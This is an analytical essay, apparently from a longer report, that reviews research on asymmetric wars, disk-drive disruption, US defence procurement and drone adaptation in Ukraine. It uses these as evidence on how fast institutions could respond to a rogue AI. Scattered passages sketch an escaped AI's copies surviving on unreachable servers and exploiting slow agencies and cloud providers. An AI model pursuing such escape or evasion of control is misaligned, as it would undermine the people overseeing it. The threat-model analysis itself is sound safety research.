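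Besides copying a strategy, the incumbent can block one that it cannot use itself, for instance by ordering hosting companies to switch off machines. It could therefore still win even if the assumption fails.

Christiano's answer to the problem of understanding is to let AI do the copying. The owner would give an aligned AI a broad instruction such as "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want", and the AI would work out which resources matter. This could make copying much faster. But an agency that needs days to approve running one tool on one network might need much longer to approve an instruction this broad.

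## Statistics on why strong states lose to weaker opponents

The side with more people, money and weapons usually wins a war, but France left Algeria in 1962 and the United States left Vietnam in 1973 without getting what they had fought for. Both wars were asymmetric conflicts, in which one side has far more material power than the other. Mack (1975) started from these two wars in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* and argued that the strong side loses because it has less at stake.

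A great power fighting abroad does not risk its own survival, so it fights a limited war. The war uses up money, soldiers and political support that its government also wants for other things. If victory does not come quickly, people at home begin to question whether the war is worth fighting. According to the summary in *How the Weak Win Wars* (Arreguín-Toft, 2001), a frustrated public in a democracy, or rival elites in an authoritarian state, then force the leaders to give up before they have won. The weak side keeps fighting because only victory ensures its survival. On this account, the strong side could lose even if it made every decision promptly.

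Arreguín-Toft doubted that a state's power determines how much it cares about a war. In 1899 Britain fought two tiny Boer republics in southern Africa because it calculated that its empire's fate depended on the sea route to India around the Cape. Mack's explanation also does not explain why some of these wars end quickly while others drag on. Weak sides also won far more often in later wars than in earlier ones. If the gap in power explained the results, they should have won about as often in 1820 as in 1970 against opponents of the same relative strength.

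### How often the strong side loses

Arreguín-Toft measured power by multiplying a state's population by the size of its armed forces. He halved the strong side's figure because a powerful state has other commitments and cannot send everything to one war. He counted a war as asymmetric if the halved figure was still at least five times the weak side's. Some writers give his threshold as 10:1 because that is the ratio before halving. For the Vietnam War, he multiplied 194 million Americans by 2.5 million troops and halved the result. That figure is about 50 times North Vietnam's, which he calculated by multiplying 19 million people by 256,000 troops.

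The tenfold threshold is lower than it sounds because the measure multiplies population by number of soldiers. A state with 3.2 times as many of each as its opponent counts as about ten times as powerful. The measure also leaves out wealth, training and technology, so the strong side's defeats include Russia's against Japan in 1904–05 and the Arab states' against Israel in 1967, which have little in common with the Vietnam War.

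The weak side won nearly 30% of the 197 wars on his list, which covers 1800 to 1998. His later book, also called *How the Weak Win Wars*, reports that the strong side's success rate fell from 88% in 1800–49 to 80% and then 65% in the next two fifty-year periods, and to 49% in 1950–99. The last figure represents 21 wars out of 43, so a few doubtful cases could move it by several points.

Arreguín-Toft counted stalemates and unfinished wars, including the Korean War, as defeats for the strong side, so some cases are doubtful. If five of the 22 defeats after 1950 were draws and we left them out, the strong side's success rate for that period would rise from 49% to 55%. That is still far below 88%, so the decline does not depend on how he coded a handful of draws.

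### When the two sides fight different kinds of war

Arreguín-Toft attributed these defeats to the combination of strategies the two sides used. A direct strategy aims to destroy the opponent's ability to fight, usually by attacking its army, while an indirect strategy aims to destroy its will to fight. The weak side's indirect strategy is guerrilla warfare, which imposes losses while avoiding pitched battles. The strong side's indirect strategy is what he calls barbarism, the systematic violation of the laws of war, mainly through violence against civilians.

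The strong side won 76% of the wars in which both sides used the same approach, direct or indirect. When the approaches differed, the weak side won 63%. These mismatched wars also lasted longer, an average of 4.86 years compared with 2.69. Arreguín-Toft argues that a mismatch lets the weak side avoid its opponent's power, which causes a delay the strong side did not expect. The strong side's leaders have promised a quick victory, so they must escalate or look incompetent. The political pressure that Mack described becomes dangerous only at that point.

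The 63% figure comes from only 22 wars, 14 of which the weak side won. Wars in which the two sides' approaches differed did become more common, rising from 6% of asymmetric wars in the first fifty years to 22% in the last. But at the average win rates, this change would raise the weak side's win rate by only about six percentage points, and it actually rose by 39. Even when the approaches matched, the strong side lost two of about 30 wars that began before 1850 and 12 of about 30 that began after 1949, so something besides the choice of strategy must have changed.

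Arreguín-Toft's coding also leaves out the delay before a side changed strategy, which a study of adaptation would need to measure. He read the history of each war and assigned it one combination of strategies. In 29 wars the strategies changed in sequence, and he used the final combination for the whole war. The Boer War of 1899–1902, for example, counts as a matched war because by the end the British were holding Boer civilians in concentration camps while the Boers fought as guerrillas. A strong side that used the wrong strategy for years, changed it and then won would look as if it had used the right one all along. This may make matching strategies look more effective than they were.

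Wars that involved several strategies at once were even harder to code. During the same years in Vietnam, American forces bombed the North, fought its regular units and fought guerrillas in the South. Arreguín-Toft writes in a note that he coded the war as mismatched, but it appears as matched in his published list.

### Armies that learn less from local people

Lyall and Wilson (2009), in *Rage Against the Machines*, objected that Arreguín-Toft had mixed guerrilla wars with conventional wars and urban revolts, which may have different causes. They also pointed out that his comparison did not control for terrain, type of government or differences in power among the wars. Their own data cover 286 insurgencies from 1800 to 2005. In each, a non-state group used guerrilla warfare against a government, and at least 1,000 people died in battle.

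Great powers won about 81% of their wars against insurgents before the First World War and 40% after it. Other states' win rate fell from 80% to 33%. Some of the remaining wars were draws, which Lyall and Wilson defined as wars in which the government conceded some but not all of the insurgents' demands.

Their explanation is that armies became mechanised. Until the First World War, soldiers got most of their food by buying, requisitioning or looting it near the fighting, so they dealt with local people constantly and learned who held power in a district and who might work with them. They were often brutal, but they knew enough to direct much of their violence at people who were helping the insurgents. A mechanised army gets its fuel and spare parts from home, lives on large bases and travels in vehicles. It also has fewer infantry, because many of its soldiers operate and repair machines.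 It therefore struggles to tell insurgents from bystanders, and when it punishes the wrong people, others join the insurgents for protection.

Vehicles let mechanised armies reach a village sooner and cover more ground. But if Lyall and Wilson are right, these armies lose as much speed in detecting and understanding as they gain in deploying and acting. Boyd would have recognised this as a failure of orientation.

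Lyall and Wilson estimate that in wars after 1917, being in the most rather than the least mechanised quarter of armies cut a state's chance of defeating insurgents by about 50%, though the uncertainty is large (95% confidence interval 7% to 89%). Strong outside support for the insurgents had a larger estimated effect (87%), as did being a foreign occupier (59%). The link between mechanisation and defeat persisted when they allowed for differences between decades, which counts against both merely having become more common at the same time.

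They also found that after 1945, states that deployed more than 25 helicopters won 4 of 32 wars, while the others won 41 of 103. This is weaker evidence, because governments may send helicopters mainly to wars that are already large or going badly.

Lyall and Wilson compared two American divisions in northern Iraq in 2003–04 to see whether mechanised troops learn less. The 4th Infantry Division had one armoured vehicle for every ten soldiers, and the 101st Air Assault Division had one mostly unarmoured vehicle for every 68. The 101st ran 200 to 250 patrols a day, nearly all on foot and 40 to 90 of them with Iraqi forces. A task force of 35,000 that included the 4th ran an average of 169 a day, mostly in vehicles. Soldiers told the researchers they learned about shopkeepers, local leaders and hiding places by walking around and talking to people.

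The comparison fits the proposed mechanism, but two divisions are too few to confirm it, and Lyall and Wilson describe the case as suggestive. Some of the difference in results could come from the 4th's area, which included Tikrit, Saddam Hussein's birthplace, where many of his generals lived, or from differences between commanders. The two researchers also interviewed only 25 soldiers and marines, and one of the researchers had served in the war as a division's chief of plans.

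If mechanisation makes states more likely to lose these wars, why did they keep mechanising? Lyall and Wilson argue in part that industrial countries had invested too much in mechanised warfare to abandon it easily, and that poorer states copied them because tanks had become part of what a modern army was supposed to look like. Afghanistan, Angola and Yemen, which faced enemies at home, built forces at least as mechanised as those of Britain or the United States. Competition did little to correct this, since conquest seldom eliminated states after 1945. This is structural inertia lasting decades, and it supports the earlier doubt about whether selection works on governments as it does on firms.

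### Other explanations for the decline

*Retribution Must Succeed Rebellion* (MacDonald, 2013) argues that the politics around colonial insurgencies changed more than the wars themselves. In the nineteenth century, colonial governments had strong political will, local collaborators, little interference from other powers and some freedom to choose their fights, which gave them the time and resources to deal with a revolt. In the twentieth century, they faced indifferent publics, hostile superpowers and a shortage of collaborators. A summary by START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, reports MacDonald's finding that colonial insurgencies after 1918 were significantly more likely to end in defeat for the colonial government.

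This finding fits both explanations, because armies mechanised in the same decades that colonial rule lost its legitimacy. Lyall and Wilson's comparison within decades gives some reason to think mechanisation mattered too. But that comparison controls only roughly for legitimacy, because in the same decade one colonial government may still have had willing collaborators while another had lost them.

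Later research on mechanisation is mixed. Caverley and Sechser (2017), cited in Mehrl's *Rage and the Machines* (2023), linked it to longer and less successful campaigns. Mehrl found no relationship between a government's mechanisation and the number of civilians its forces deliberately killed in conflicts from 1989 to 2016, although mechanised forces might be expected to kill more if they know less. Rebels facing more mechanised armies did kill more civilians. Mehrl suggests that vehicles make an army stronger in battle as well as less informed. The two effects could cancel out for the government's own violence, while the rebels, under more military pressure, turn to coercion.

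Fighting in Iraq suggests that commanders can partly overcome the problem. Van Wie's *Rethinking Counterinsurgent Force Design and Employment* describes an American armoured brigade that arrived in Ramadi in 2006, when insurgents controlled most of the city and made close to 100 attacks a day. The brigade first used its tanks to clear areas. As it regained control, it sent more soldiers out on foot and set up 12 outposts around the city. Violence fell steadily during its nine months there.

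Van Wie, an infantry officer, and his co-author Jacob Walden concluded from this and other cases that how an army uses its forces matters more than how many vehicles it has. The brigade did not need to wait for new equipment, so it avoided the slowest part of adaptation. However, their most prominent case, Ramadi, is a success, so we would also need to know how many similar brigades failed to adjust and what else changed in the city in those months.

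### Outlasting and outpacing

A weak side can beat a strong one by deciding the contest early, before the strong side can respond effectively, or by surviving and prolonging the contest until the strong side gives up. Mack and Arreguín-Toft mostly explain how weak sides outlast strong ones, so the falling success of strong states is poor evidence that faster opponents beat slower ones.

Arreguín-Toft thought American forces in Vietnam were good at finding new tactics and judged that they had defeated the North militarily by 1969. North Vietnam's leaders then reduced the fighting, withdrew some of their troops and waited for American public opinion to force the United States out. Faster decisions might have helped the United States win before the public lost patience, but they would have done little against an opponent content to wait. North Vietnam could also switch between kinds of war more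 easily, because it already had one force trained for conventional battles and another for guerrilla warfare. That advantage came from preparation, as did the U.S. Navy's readiness for a blockade in 1962.

Some weak sides did win quickly. Israel won the 1967 war in six days. Russia, the stronger side, took from 1830 to 1859 to conquer the Murids, Muslim tribes in the mountains of the Caucasus. The Murids attacked Russian columns from the beech forests of Chechnya and disappeared before the Russians could respond. The Russians eventually cut down the forests and brought up heavy artillery to destroy the mountain strongholds. Russia was slow, but it won because it could keep fighting for almost three decades.

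A strong side could also lose the war by acting fast. In 1957 French forces used torture to defeat insurgents in Algiers quickly. When the torture became public, it strengthened opposition to the war in France and resistance in Algeria, and France gave up its claims within about four years.

A researcher testing whether faster learners win would have to record when each side first had evidence that its strategy was failing, when it chose another and when its troops were using it. Neither Arreguín-Toft nor Lyall and Wilson recorded these dates, and nor did Johnson and colleagues, who analysed the intervals between fatal attacks. Lyall and Wilson do argue that poor information delays learning, so that an army may recognise its mistake only after an insurgency has become established. They cite Algeria, Vietnam and Chechnya as examples, but their statistics test whether mechanised armies lose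 more often and do not measure how long any army took to learn. The 29 wars with successive strategies would be a natural place to start, although historians might disagree about when a side should have known that it was failing.

The way researchers selected wars also limits what we can infer about speed. Arreguín-Toft included only wars that averaged at least 1,000 battle deaths a year, and Lyall and Wilson required 1,000 in total. If a government ends a revolt in its first week by arresting the leaders, neither dataset includes it. The data therefore omit many cases in which a state responded fast enough. Lyall and Wilson also believe they have undercounted insurgencies before 1900, particularly those in which the state destroyed the insurgents and their society. Adding these would make the later decline in states' win rate look even steeper.

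The comparison with a rogue AI is weakest where the strong side was a foreign power that could withdraw. Lyall and Wilson found that occupiers did worse than other governments after 1917. The option of leaving may explain this, but so may nationalist resistance. A society whose hospitals and power stations are at risk has much more at stake than the United States had in Vietnam, so it is less likely to give up for the reason Mack described. It also cannot limit its losses by withdrawing, as a foreign power can.

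Individual institutions may still give up. Guerrillas need a sanctuary and a population that supports them. The copies of an escaped AI system would similarly need servers that the authorities cannot reach and some way to pay for them. If they had both, they might survive quietly for months. In that time, a company that has cleaned its own machines may stop paying for the search, and an agency may move its staff to something more urgent.

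## Studies of established firms overtaken by newcomers

Trade publications record the year each firm first sold a new kind of product, so business researchers can often date a firm's changes more precisely than historians can date a losing army's decision to change its methods. Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, used such records on hard disk drives to explain how a well-managed firm can still lose its market to a newcomer.

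### How good disk-drive firms lost their markets

*The Innovator's Dilemma* (Christensen, 1997) studies disk-drive makers. A friend had advised Christensen to do as geneticists do and study fruit flies, which live for about a day, and disk-drive makers were the nearest equivalent in business. From the 1970s to the 1990s, the usual disk diameter shrank from 14 inches to 8, 5.25, 3.5 and then 2.5, and new firms arrived with each size.

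Smaller disk drives were at first worse at what existing buyers cared about. Makers of mainframe computers wanted more storage, and the early 8-inch drives held much less than the 14-inch ones. Makers of minicomputers had less room in their machines and were happy to use the smaller drives. Christensen calls a technology disruptive if it disappoints the main market at first but suits a new or smaller one. Established firms were usually good at developing sustaining technologies, which improve what their customers already buy.

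Seagate, a leading maker of 5.25-inch drives for desktop computers, had working 3.5-inch prototypes by 1985. Its marketing staff showed them to desktop makers, who wanted more storage instead, and managers shelved the project. Meanwhile, former employees of Seagate and another drive maker founded Conner Peripherals, which sold 3.5-inch drives to makers of portable computers, who needed small, light drives. Seagate did not ship its own until 1988 because it had relied on desktop makers to judge whether the technology mattered.

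Christensen and Bower (1996), in *Customer power, strategic investment, and the failure of leading firms*, trace such mistakes to the way firms allocate money and staff. A project for a powerful customer gains support inside the firm, while one that has no customers yet gets little. But disk drives can improve faster than buyers' needs grow. Once the small drives hold enough for desktop users, the newcomers can move into the main market with several years of experience making them. The established firm's managers may have made a defensible choice at every budget meeting.

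### Different reasons for being late

A firm can also understand a new product well and still hold back because it would take sales from the old one, an effect economists call cannibalisation. Suppose an old drive earns its maker $40 and a new one $50. A newcomer gains $50 from each customer, but the established firm gains only $10 from a customer who switches from its old drive. If that customer would otherwise buy from the newcomer, however, the established firm gains the full $50, and it may want to move first to discourage others from entering, a motive called pre-emption.

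Other firms are late because they misunderstand what has changed. In *Architectural Innovation*, Henderson and Clark (1990) studied makers of photolithographic aligners, machines that help transfer circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. An architectural innovation keeps most of a product's components but changes how they fit together. A firm's departments and habits of communication tend to follow the old arrangement, with one team for each part, so nobody may be responsible for noticing that the parts now interact differently. Engineers at Kasper Instruments examined a rival aligner from Canon and dismissed it as a copy of their own. Henderson and Clark write that the loss of knowledge about how parts fit together is hard for firms to recognise and correct.

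The aligner industry went through four such waves. *The Other Disruption* (2017) notes that prices remained stable throughout, so cheap low-end products cannot explain the upheaval, as they might in many of Christensen's examples. An agency could make the same error with a rogue AI system that combines familiar techniques in an unfamiliar way, because its malware team and its fraud team might each see something ordinary.

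Recognising a threat does not necessarily solve the problem either. Clark Gilbert studied how newspapers responded to the internet and distinguished resource rigidity, a failure to change where a firm invests, from routine rigidity, a failure to change how it uses those investments. According to the summary in ESCP's *Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change is necessary*, Gilbert found that managers who perceived a threat overcame resource rigidity but made routine rigidity worse, so they spent more money in the old way.

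According to Nieman Reports, 54% of online managers interviewed at the 100 largest American newspapers in 2000 called the internet a powerful or extremely powerful threat, and about half of the papers took more than 75% of their websites' content straight from the printed edition. These figures fit Gilbert's account, but alone they do not show that managers who saw a threat copied more, since many of them could have commissioned new material.

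Gilbert's distinction suggests that an emergency budget may not be enough. After a serious AI incident, a government might find money within weeks but still run every purchase through the committees that delayed the last one. More money would also have done little to help Kasper, whose engineers already had the rival machine to examine.

### How much of the delay was deliberate?

In *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (2013), economist Mitsuru Igami tried to measure how much each incentive mattered in the disk drive industry, using 1,378 yearly observations of firms from an industry publication. Across the changes in disk size, only about half of the incumbents ever moved to the next size, and those that did moved about two years after the newcomers.

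He then focused on the change from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives between 1981 and 1998, because both sizes competed for the same desktop computers. First he used prices and sales to estimate how readily buyers would substitute one size for the other. He combined this with estimates of production costs to calculate the profit a firm could expect in any year, given how many rivals sold each type. Finally he estimated the costs of switching or entering that best explained what the firms had done. If few firms made a move that looked profitable, for example, he inferred that the move was expensive.

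Igami could then simulate the industry's history with one incentive removed. For each year, he compared the share of newcomers that had adopted the new drive with the share of incumbents that had, and he averaged the difference over the first half of the period.

| Simulation | Average gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Estimated model with all incentives | 10.32 |
| Incumbents ignore losses to their old product | 5.27 |
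| Firms ignore their effect on rivals' decisions | 16.45 |
| Incumbents and newcomers face equal switching costs | 51.73 |

Cannibalisation therefore accounts for about half of the gap. Igami reports 51% in the text, but the figures in the table give 49%. In the journal version, Igami (2017) puts the share at 57% or more. Pre-emption and the incumbents' cost advantage explain none of the delay, because both made incumbents faster. Without pre-emption the gap would have been 59% larger, and without the cost advantage about five times as large.

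Igami removed cannibalisation in a simulation by splitting each incumbent into two independent firms, one selling old drives and the other free to develop new ones. About as many incumbents as newcomers then ended up making 3.5-inch drives. A real company can set up a separate division, but its head office may still protect the old product when it sets the budget.

These results suggest that some of what looks like structural inertia is a choice. The managers may have been able to move but preferred to wait. Igami draws this conclusion, with two qualifications about costs. First, the estimated cost of entry for a newcomer was 4.60 in the model's units, compared with 1.99 for an incumbent's switch, but a newcomer that later left the industry could recover 4.00. Only 0.60 of its cost was therefore lost, and newcomers may have been better at the innovation itself. Second, the estimates are net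 figures, so an incumbent with a slow bureaucracy and an excellent sales force could still have low costs overall.

A more basic limitation is that the firms in Igami's model foresee demand and production costs perfectly, so the model cannot represent mistakes like Seagate's about who would want a small drive or Kasper's about a rival's machine. It also covers the change in drive size where old and new drives competed most directly, and cannibalisation should matter most there. Igami could not calculate useful standard errors for the switching costs, so the precision of these shares is unclear.

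In the model, a delay can become permanent. An incumbent's estimated chance of switching to 3.5-inch drives in a given year rose to 37% as 1988 approached and then dropped to 1%. By then about a dozen firms were selling the drives, and a thirteenth could not expect to earn back its investment. Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption fails here because it requires a strategy to work as well for a latecomer as for the first to use it.

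Being first did not guarantee success, though. Rodime, a small Scottish firm, was the first to produce 3.5-inch drives in volume, in 1983. It later spent years suing rivals over a patent on the idea, and in 1991 it announced that it would file for bankruptcy and stop making drives. The number of newcomers selling the new size peaked at ten, and the number of incumbents at seven. By 1998, three of the newcomers and four of the incumbents remained. These numbers are tiny, but incumbents that made the change seem to have had at least as good a chance of surviving as newcomers.

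### Established firms that kept their lead

Chandy and Tellis (2000), in *The Incumbent's Curse?*, examined who introduced 93 radical innovations in consumer durables and office products. Small firms and outsiders introduced slightly more of the early ones, but large and established firms introduced the majority after the Second World War. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Succeed with Radical Innovation*, J.P. Eggers and Aseem Kaul more recently found that incumbents were more likely than smaller firms to pursue technological opportunities and more likely to succeed.

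This can be reconciled with Christensen. If one of ten established firms introduces a radical product and the other nine go under, counting innovations gives one success for incumbents, while counting firms gives nine failures. The count of innovations may be more relevant to a country that needs only one agency to have a working tool, provided other agencies are allowed to use it.

An incumbent can survive even with an inferior product. Tripsas (1997), in *Unraveling the Process of Creative Destruction*, studied the makers of typesetting machines from 1886 to 1990, through three generations of radical technical change. Established firms often invested heavily in the new technology and still built worse versions than the newcomers did. They were protected by their complementary assets, the things a firm needs besides the technology to profit from it. For example, they owned libraries of typefaces,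 and a printer whose customers expected a particular typeface could not easily buy a machine that lacked it. A state's legal authority over hosting companies is a similar asset, since a rogue AI system cannot acquire it by acting quickly.

Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh questioned whether disruption is as common as its popularity suggests. For MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, they took 77 examples from books by Christensen and his co-author and asked experts on each industry whether four elements of the theory were present. King's later article, *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation*, and a summary in Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* (2015) give the results:

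- In 53 cases, the incumbents had been steadily improving their products.
- In 17 cases, those improvements had gone beyond what mainstream customers wanted.
- In a little over 60% of cases, the incumbents had been capable of responding.
- In a little over 60% of cases, a disruptive newcomer had displaced them.

Only seven cases, or 9%, had all four. If the four elements were unrelated, about four cases would have had them all by chance.

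Digitopoly calls this a very literal reading of the theory. The test is demanding because a case fails if one element is missing. Most cases fail because customers still wanted further improvements, which is little evidence of whether the incumbent was slow. The expert judgements are also limited, with 79 experts for 77 cases, or roughly one opinion per case. e-Literate reports that 58% of the experts were academics. Christensen blamed blunt statistical measures for the lack of numerical support and preferred detailed case studies.

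In nearly 40% of cases, the incumbents could not have responded effectively, which may be the most useful figure for decision speed. For example, no post office could have prevented the arrival of email by deciding sooner.

### Studies that timed the decisions

The year a product launched depends on both how long the firm took to decide and how long it took to build the product. A smaller body of research covers the decisions themselves. Eisenhardt (1989), in *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments*, studied the executive teams of eight microcomputer firms and found that the fast teams used more information and considered more alternatives than the slow ones.

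The fast teams followed current figures on their own operations closely, so they had less to find out when a choice arose. They also compared several options at once, which showed them each option's weaknesses and gave them a fallback. The chief executive asked the whole team for views but relied mostly on one or two experienced colleagues. If the team could not agree, the executives responsible made the choice anyway.

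Eisenhardt derived these explanations from the eight firms that illustrate them, so they are hypotheses more than tested results. Her firms were also young and small compared with a ministry, and even the fast ones took weeks or months to make a major decision. But she agrees with Boyd that preparation and shared understanding allow speed. Slow teams may be gathering facts they should already have had.

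In *Strategic decision speed and firm performance* (2003), Baum and Wally collected data from a larger sample of 318 chief executives between 1996 and 2000. They found that firms that made strategic decisions faster later had higher growth and profits. Because they compared decision speed with later performance, the result is harder to dismiss as executives at successful firms remembering themselves as decisive.

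The link between fast decisions and firm performance could still mislead. A competent management team may decide quickly and also run a profitable firm, without the speed causing the profit. If so, hurrying a less competent team would only produce bad decisions sooner. The chief executives supplied the measures of both speed and performance, and one with a flattering view of the firm could exaggerate both. The years 1996 to 2000 were also a boom, when many hasty bets had not yet gone wrong. A survey also cannot show how a firm would have done if it had taken another month over the same decision. Shepherd (2020) notes that studies of strategic decision speed are few and their results conflict, and that researchers still do not know whether speed helps or harms the quality of decisions.

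Formal procedure does not seem to hold firms back in general. *How Do CEOs Make Strategy?*, a survey of 262 chief executives who had attended Harvard Business School, found that more structured ways of making strategy went with larger firms and faster growth in employment. This doesn't show that procedure causes growth, because large firms may need more structure. The survey also used a change in the school's required strategy course to compare otherwise similar graduates, and traced some of the differences in how they decide to what they were taught. An institution can probably train people to decide differently, but the survey doesn't show whether they would then decide well under attack.

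### Buying the winner

A firm that has fallen behind can often pay to catch up. IBM and Fujitsu ended their dispute with Rodime in 1991 by taking licences to its patent. Firms can also buy their rivals, unless a regulator stops them. Igami and Uetake (2016) describe how about a dozen disk-drive makers consolidated into three within 20 years, and suggest, based on simulations, that regulators should block mergers once five or fewer firms remain. An agency has no such option against a rogue AI system, because buying the company that built it would not stop the system's copies.

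A newcomer in a market also has to win customers, which takes time, and the established firm can see its own sales falling meanwhile. Disk-drive incumbents could be two years late and still recover because newcomers grew only as fast as people bought their drives. An AI system that breaks into servers does not need customers, and the servers' owners may not notice that anything is missing.

Cannibalisation should matter less to a public agency, which loses no sales by stopping an attack, but it could matter a great deal to the companies whose help the agency needs. A cloud provider that suspends a suspicious account loses that account's fees, and may lose legitimate customers if it disconnects the wrong machines. Even a provider that understands the danger and has staff ready to act could find it profitable to wait for more evidence.

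## Audits of weapons buying compared with adaptation at the front

Congress decides what the United States Defense Department may buy, often item by item. The department therefore usually cannot move money to a new product as soon as its managers agree, as a disk-drive maker trying to catch up with a newcomer could. Congress's auditors have reported on the results every year for more than two decades, so the department's adaptation time is unusually well documented.

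### From a need to a fielded weapon

Suppose an American unit discovers in November 2026 that it needs a new kind of drone. Under the traditional procedure, its service first writes a requirement, a formal statement of what the weapon must do, and a council of senior officers from all the services reviews it. The service then has to get the money through a cycle of planning, programming, budgeting and execution (PPBE), which dates from the 1960s.

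The Commission on PPBE Reform's *Final Report* (2024), based on two years' work by a panel that Congress set up, describes the defence budget cycle. Planners turn national strategy into guidance. Each service spends at least a year deciding which programmes to fund over the next five years, and the Secretary of Defense's staff and the White House budget office review its proposals. The president's budget is due in Congress in early February, for a fiscal year that begins on 1 October.

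By November 2026, the budget for the year beginning in October 2027 is nearly finished, and late changes usually need the backing of very senior officials. The drone will probably have to wait for the next budget, whose money arrives in October 2028 at the earliest, almost two years after the unit noticed the need.

The service must also choose a supplier, and a losing bidder can challenge the choice. One such protest contributed to a decision to cut a batch of military satellites from 210 to 190. Once the service has a supplier, engineers test the weapon, soldiers try it in realistic conditions, and its software needs separate security approval.

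This timetable depends on Congress passing the budget on time, which it seldom does. When the budget is late, the government usually runs on a continuing resolution, a temporary law that continues funding at roughly the previous year's level. These laws generally forbid new starts, meaning activities that Congress has not funded before. An army can therefore keep buying last year's drone but may not be able to begin buying a better one. The Commission found that some parts of the department interpreted the ban more strictly than others, so the same purchase might go ahead in one service and wait in another.

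Fiscal year 2025 was the first that the armed forces spent entirely under a continuing resolution, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. The final bill for 2026 came out in January, more than three months late. The Senate's bill for 2027, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), was still a committee draft on 15 November 2026, six weeks into the year it was meant to fund.

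### Why money is hard to move

The unit's commander cannot freely use money that Congress has already approved for something else. Congress divides defence money by type of spending, such as research, procurement or operations (officials call these "colors of money"), and then into lines for particular programmes. A service can move small sums between lines on its own authority, but it has to ask the congressional committees to move larger ones.

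The Commission wanted to loosen these rules. Federal News Network's *Congress pushes back on parts of DoD's acquisition reform agenda* (2026) describes what Congress's negotiators put in the 2026 defence spending bill, and the outcome was mixed:

| What the Commission proposed in 2024 | Outcome by early 2026 |
|---|---|
| Merge small budget lines | Negotiators approved all 13 mergers that the Army requested |
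| Let services move larger sums on their own | Congress allowed some flexibility in 2024, but negotiators refused to raise the Army's $15 million threshold to $50 million for procurement and $25 million for research |
| Permit some new starts under continuing resolutions | Negotiators saw no compelling case for changing the rules on new starts |
| Fit the types of money to the way programmes work | The Pentagon ran pilot projects, but negotiators saw no compelling case for a single type |

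Defense Daily's *Army Pursuing Budget Line Consolidation For C2 In FY '27* (2026) recounts that the Army had wanted more freedom in managing $2.4 billion for drones, defences against drones and electronic warfare. General Randy George, then the Army's chief of staff, wanted a pot of money for drones that it could invest in whatever was working well. Congressional negotiators replied that much of the time their committees spend on such requests is spent waiting for the Pentagon to justify them. They added that the department had offered no quantitative analysis showing that looser rules would help.

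In July 2025, Congress gave the department about $152 billion outside the annual budget. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hurst*, a former Army official now in industry said the money gave the department more room because Congress had not divided it into colours. Yet after almost a year the department had obligated only half of it, meaning that it had signed contracts or otherwise committed to pay. The Senate committee called this pace demonstrably slower than with ordinary appropriations.

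By the end of September 2026, the Pentagon reported that it had obligated 97.5%. If both figures use the same total, it committed roughly $72 billion in about three months. This is a poor test of whether flexible money speeds up buying, because the department had several years to spend it and so had less reason to hurry at first. The figures also don't show how many weapons were delivered. Still, the spending pattern suggests that budget rules are only one of the things that slow the department down.

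### How long the large programmes take

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reported in its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) that major weapons take an average of just over 12 years to deliver. GAO's *Defense Acquisition Reform* (2025) had put the average at almost 12 years.

GAO counts the months from a programme's official start to its initial operational capability, which usually means that some units have received the weapon and can operate and maintain it. Of the 75 major programmes in the portfolio, 43 have reached this point, after an average of 132 months, or 11 years. Another 17 have not reached it and are forecast to take an average of 149 months, or about 12.4 years. The remaining 15 have no date or a classified one. The average for the 60 programmes with dates is about 11.4 years. The headline figure is closer to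 the forecast for unfinished programmes than to the average for finished ones.

The forecasts are probably too optimistic. GAO found that eight programmes had postponed tests or production decisions in the past year without changing their final delivery date, which leaves less time between those steps and delivery. Six programmes had yet to set a new date, most of them because of long delays, and GAO left them out of the average.

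Cancelled programmes never deliver, so they don't lengthen the average delivery time either. The Army ended its M-10 Booker armoured vehicle programme after more than seven years of development. The Air Force recommended cancelling a control system for GPS satellites after more than 13 years and $7 billion.

Other omissions make the 12-year average for the largest projects a poor guide to the rest of military buying, some of which could be much faster. The 75 programmes include aircraft carriers and nuclear submarines. To count as major, a programme normally has to cost more than $1 billion in research or $4.5 billion in procurement, so most cheap drones and small software projects don't qualify. GAO also excludes classified programmes and the Missile Defense Agency's main system.

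The Pentagon also has a quicker route, called the middle tier of acquisition, which is supposed to produce a working prototype or begin fielding within five years. The F-15EX fighter, an updated version of an old aircraft, reached full-rate production that way on time. However, 18 of the 40 programmes that GAO examined had entered this route between 2018 and 2025 with technology that was not ready. The Army identified the critical technologies for its XM30 combat vehicle only seven years after the programme joined, and several turned out to be immature. The quicker route therefore mainly helps when most of the technology already exists.

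### Measure and countermeasure in Ukraine

Armies in Ukraine have adapted much faster, though nobody has timed them as systematically as GAO times programmes. One widely quoted figure is for Excalibur, a GPS-guided American artillery shell. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Congress in March 2024 that the shell's success rate had fallen from 70% to 6% within six weeks as Russian forces learned to jam it. The Washington Post later reported that confidential Ukrainian assessments also showed the rate falling below 10%, but over a period of months. Without the counts of shots and hits behind these percentages, we can only say that the shell lost most of its effectiveness within a few weeks to a few months of its introduction.

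Pilots first steered small drones by radio on a handful of common frequencies, which both armies learned to jam. When units switched to other frequencies, the enemy learned to jam those too, and this has happened several times. A workshop near the front can change a drone's frequency in days by fitting a different radio.

In the spring of 2024, Ukrainian troops began finding Russian drones that trailed a thin optical fibre back to the pilot. These drones need no radio link, so jamming does not stop them. Russia used them heavily in its Kursk region from that August, but Ukraine did not have large numbers of its own until 2025. Soldiers on both sides now hang nets over roads and carry shotguns, which give only partial protection.

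Some countermeasures took years. Russia began attacking Ukraine with Shahed drones, an Iranian design that flies long distances and explodes on impact, in September 2022. Ukraine used missiles and machine guns on pickup trucks against them, and later added a network of microphones to track them. Russia responded by flying the drones higher, out of the guns' range. Ukraine needed a cheap weapon that could reach them, and introduced interceptor drones on a large scale in 2025, nearly three years after the first attacks. New kinds of weapon seem to take longer than the weeks that commanders and manufacturers often cite for the war's cycle of innovation, though that figure seems right for changes to radios and software.

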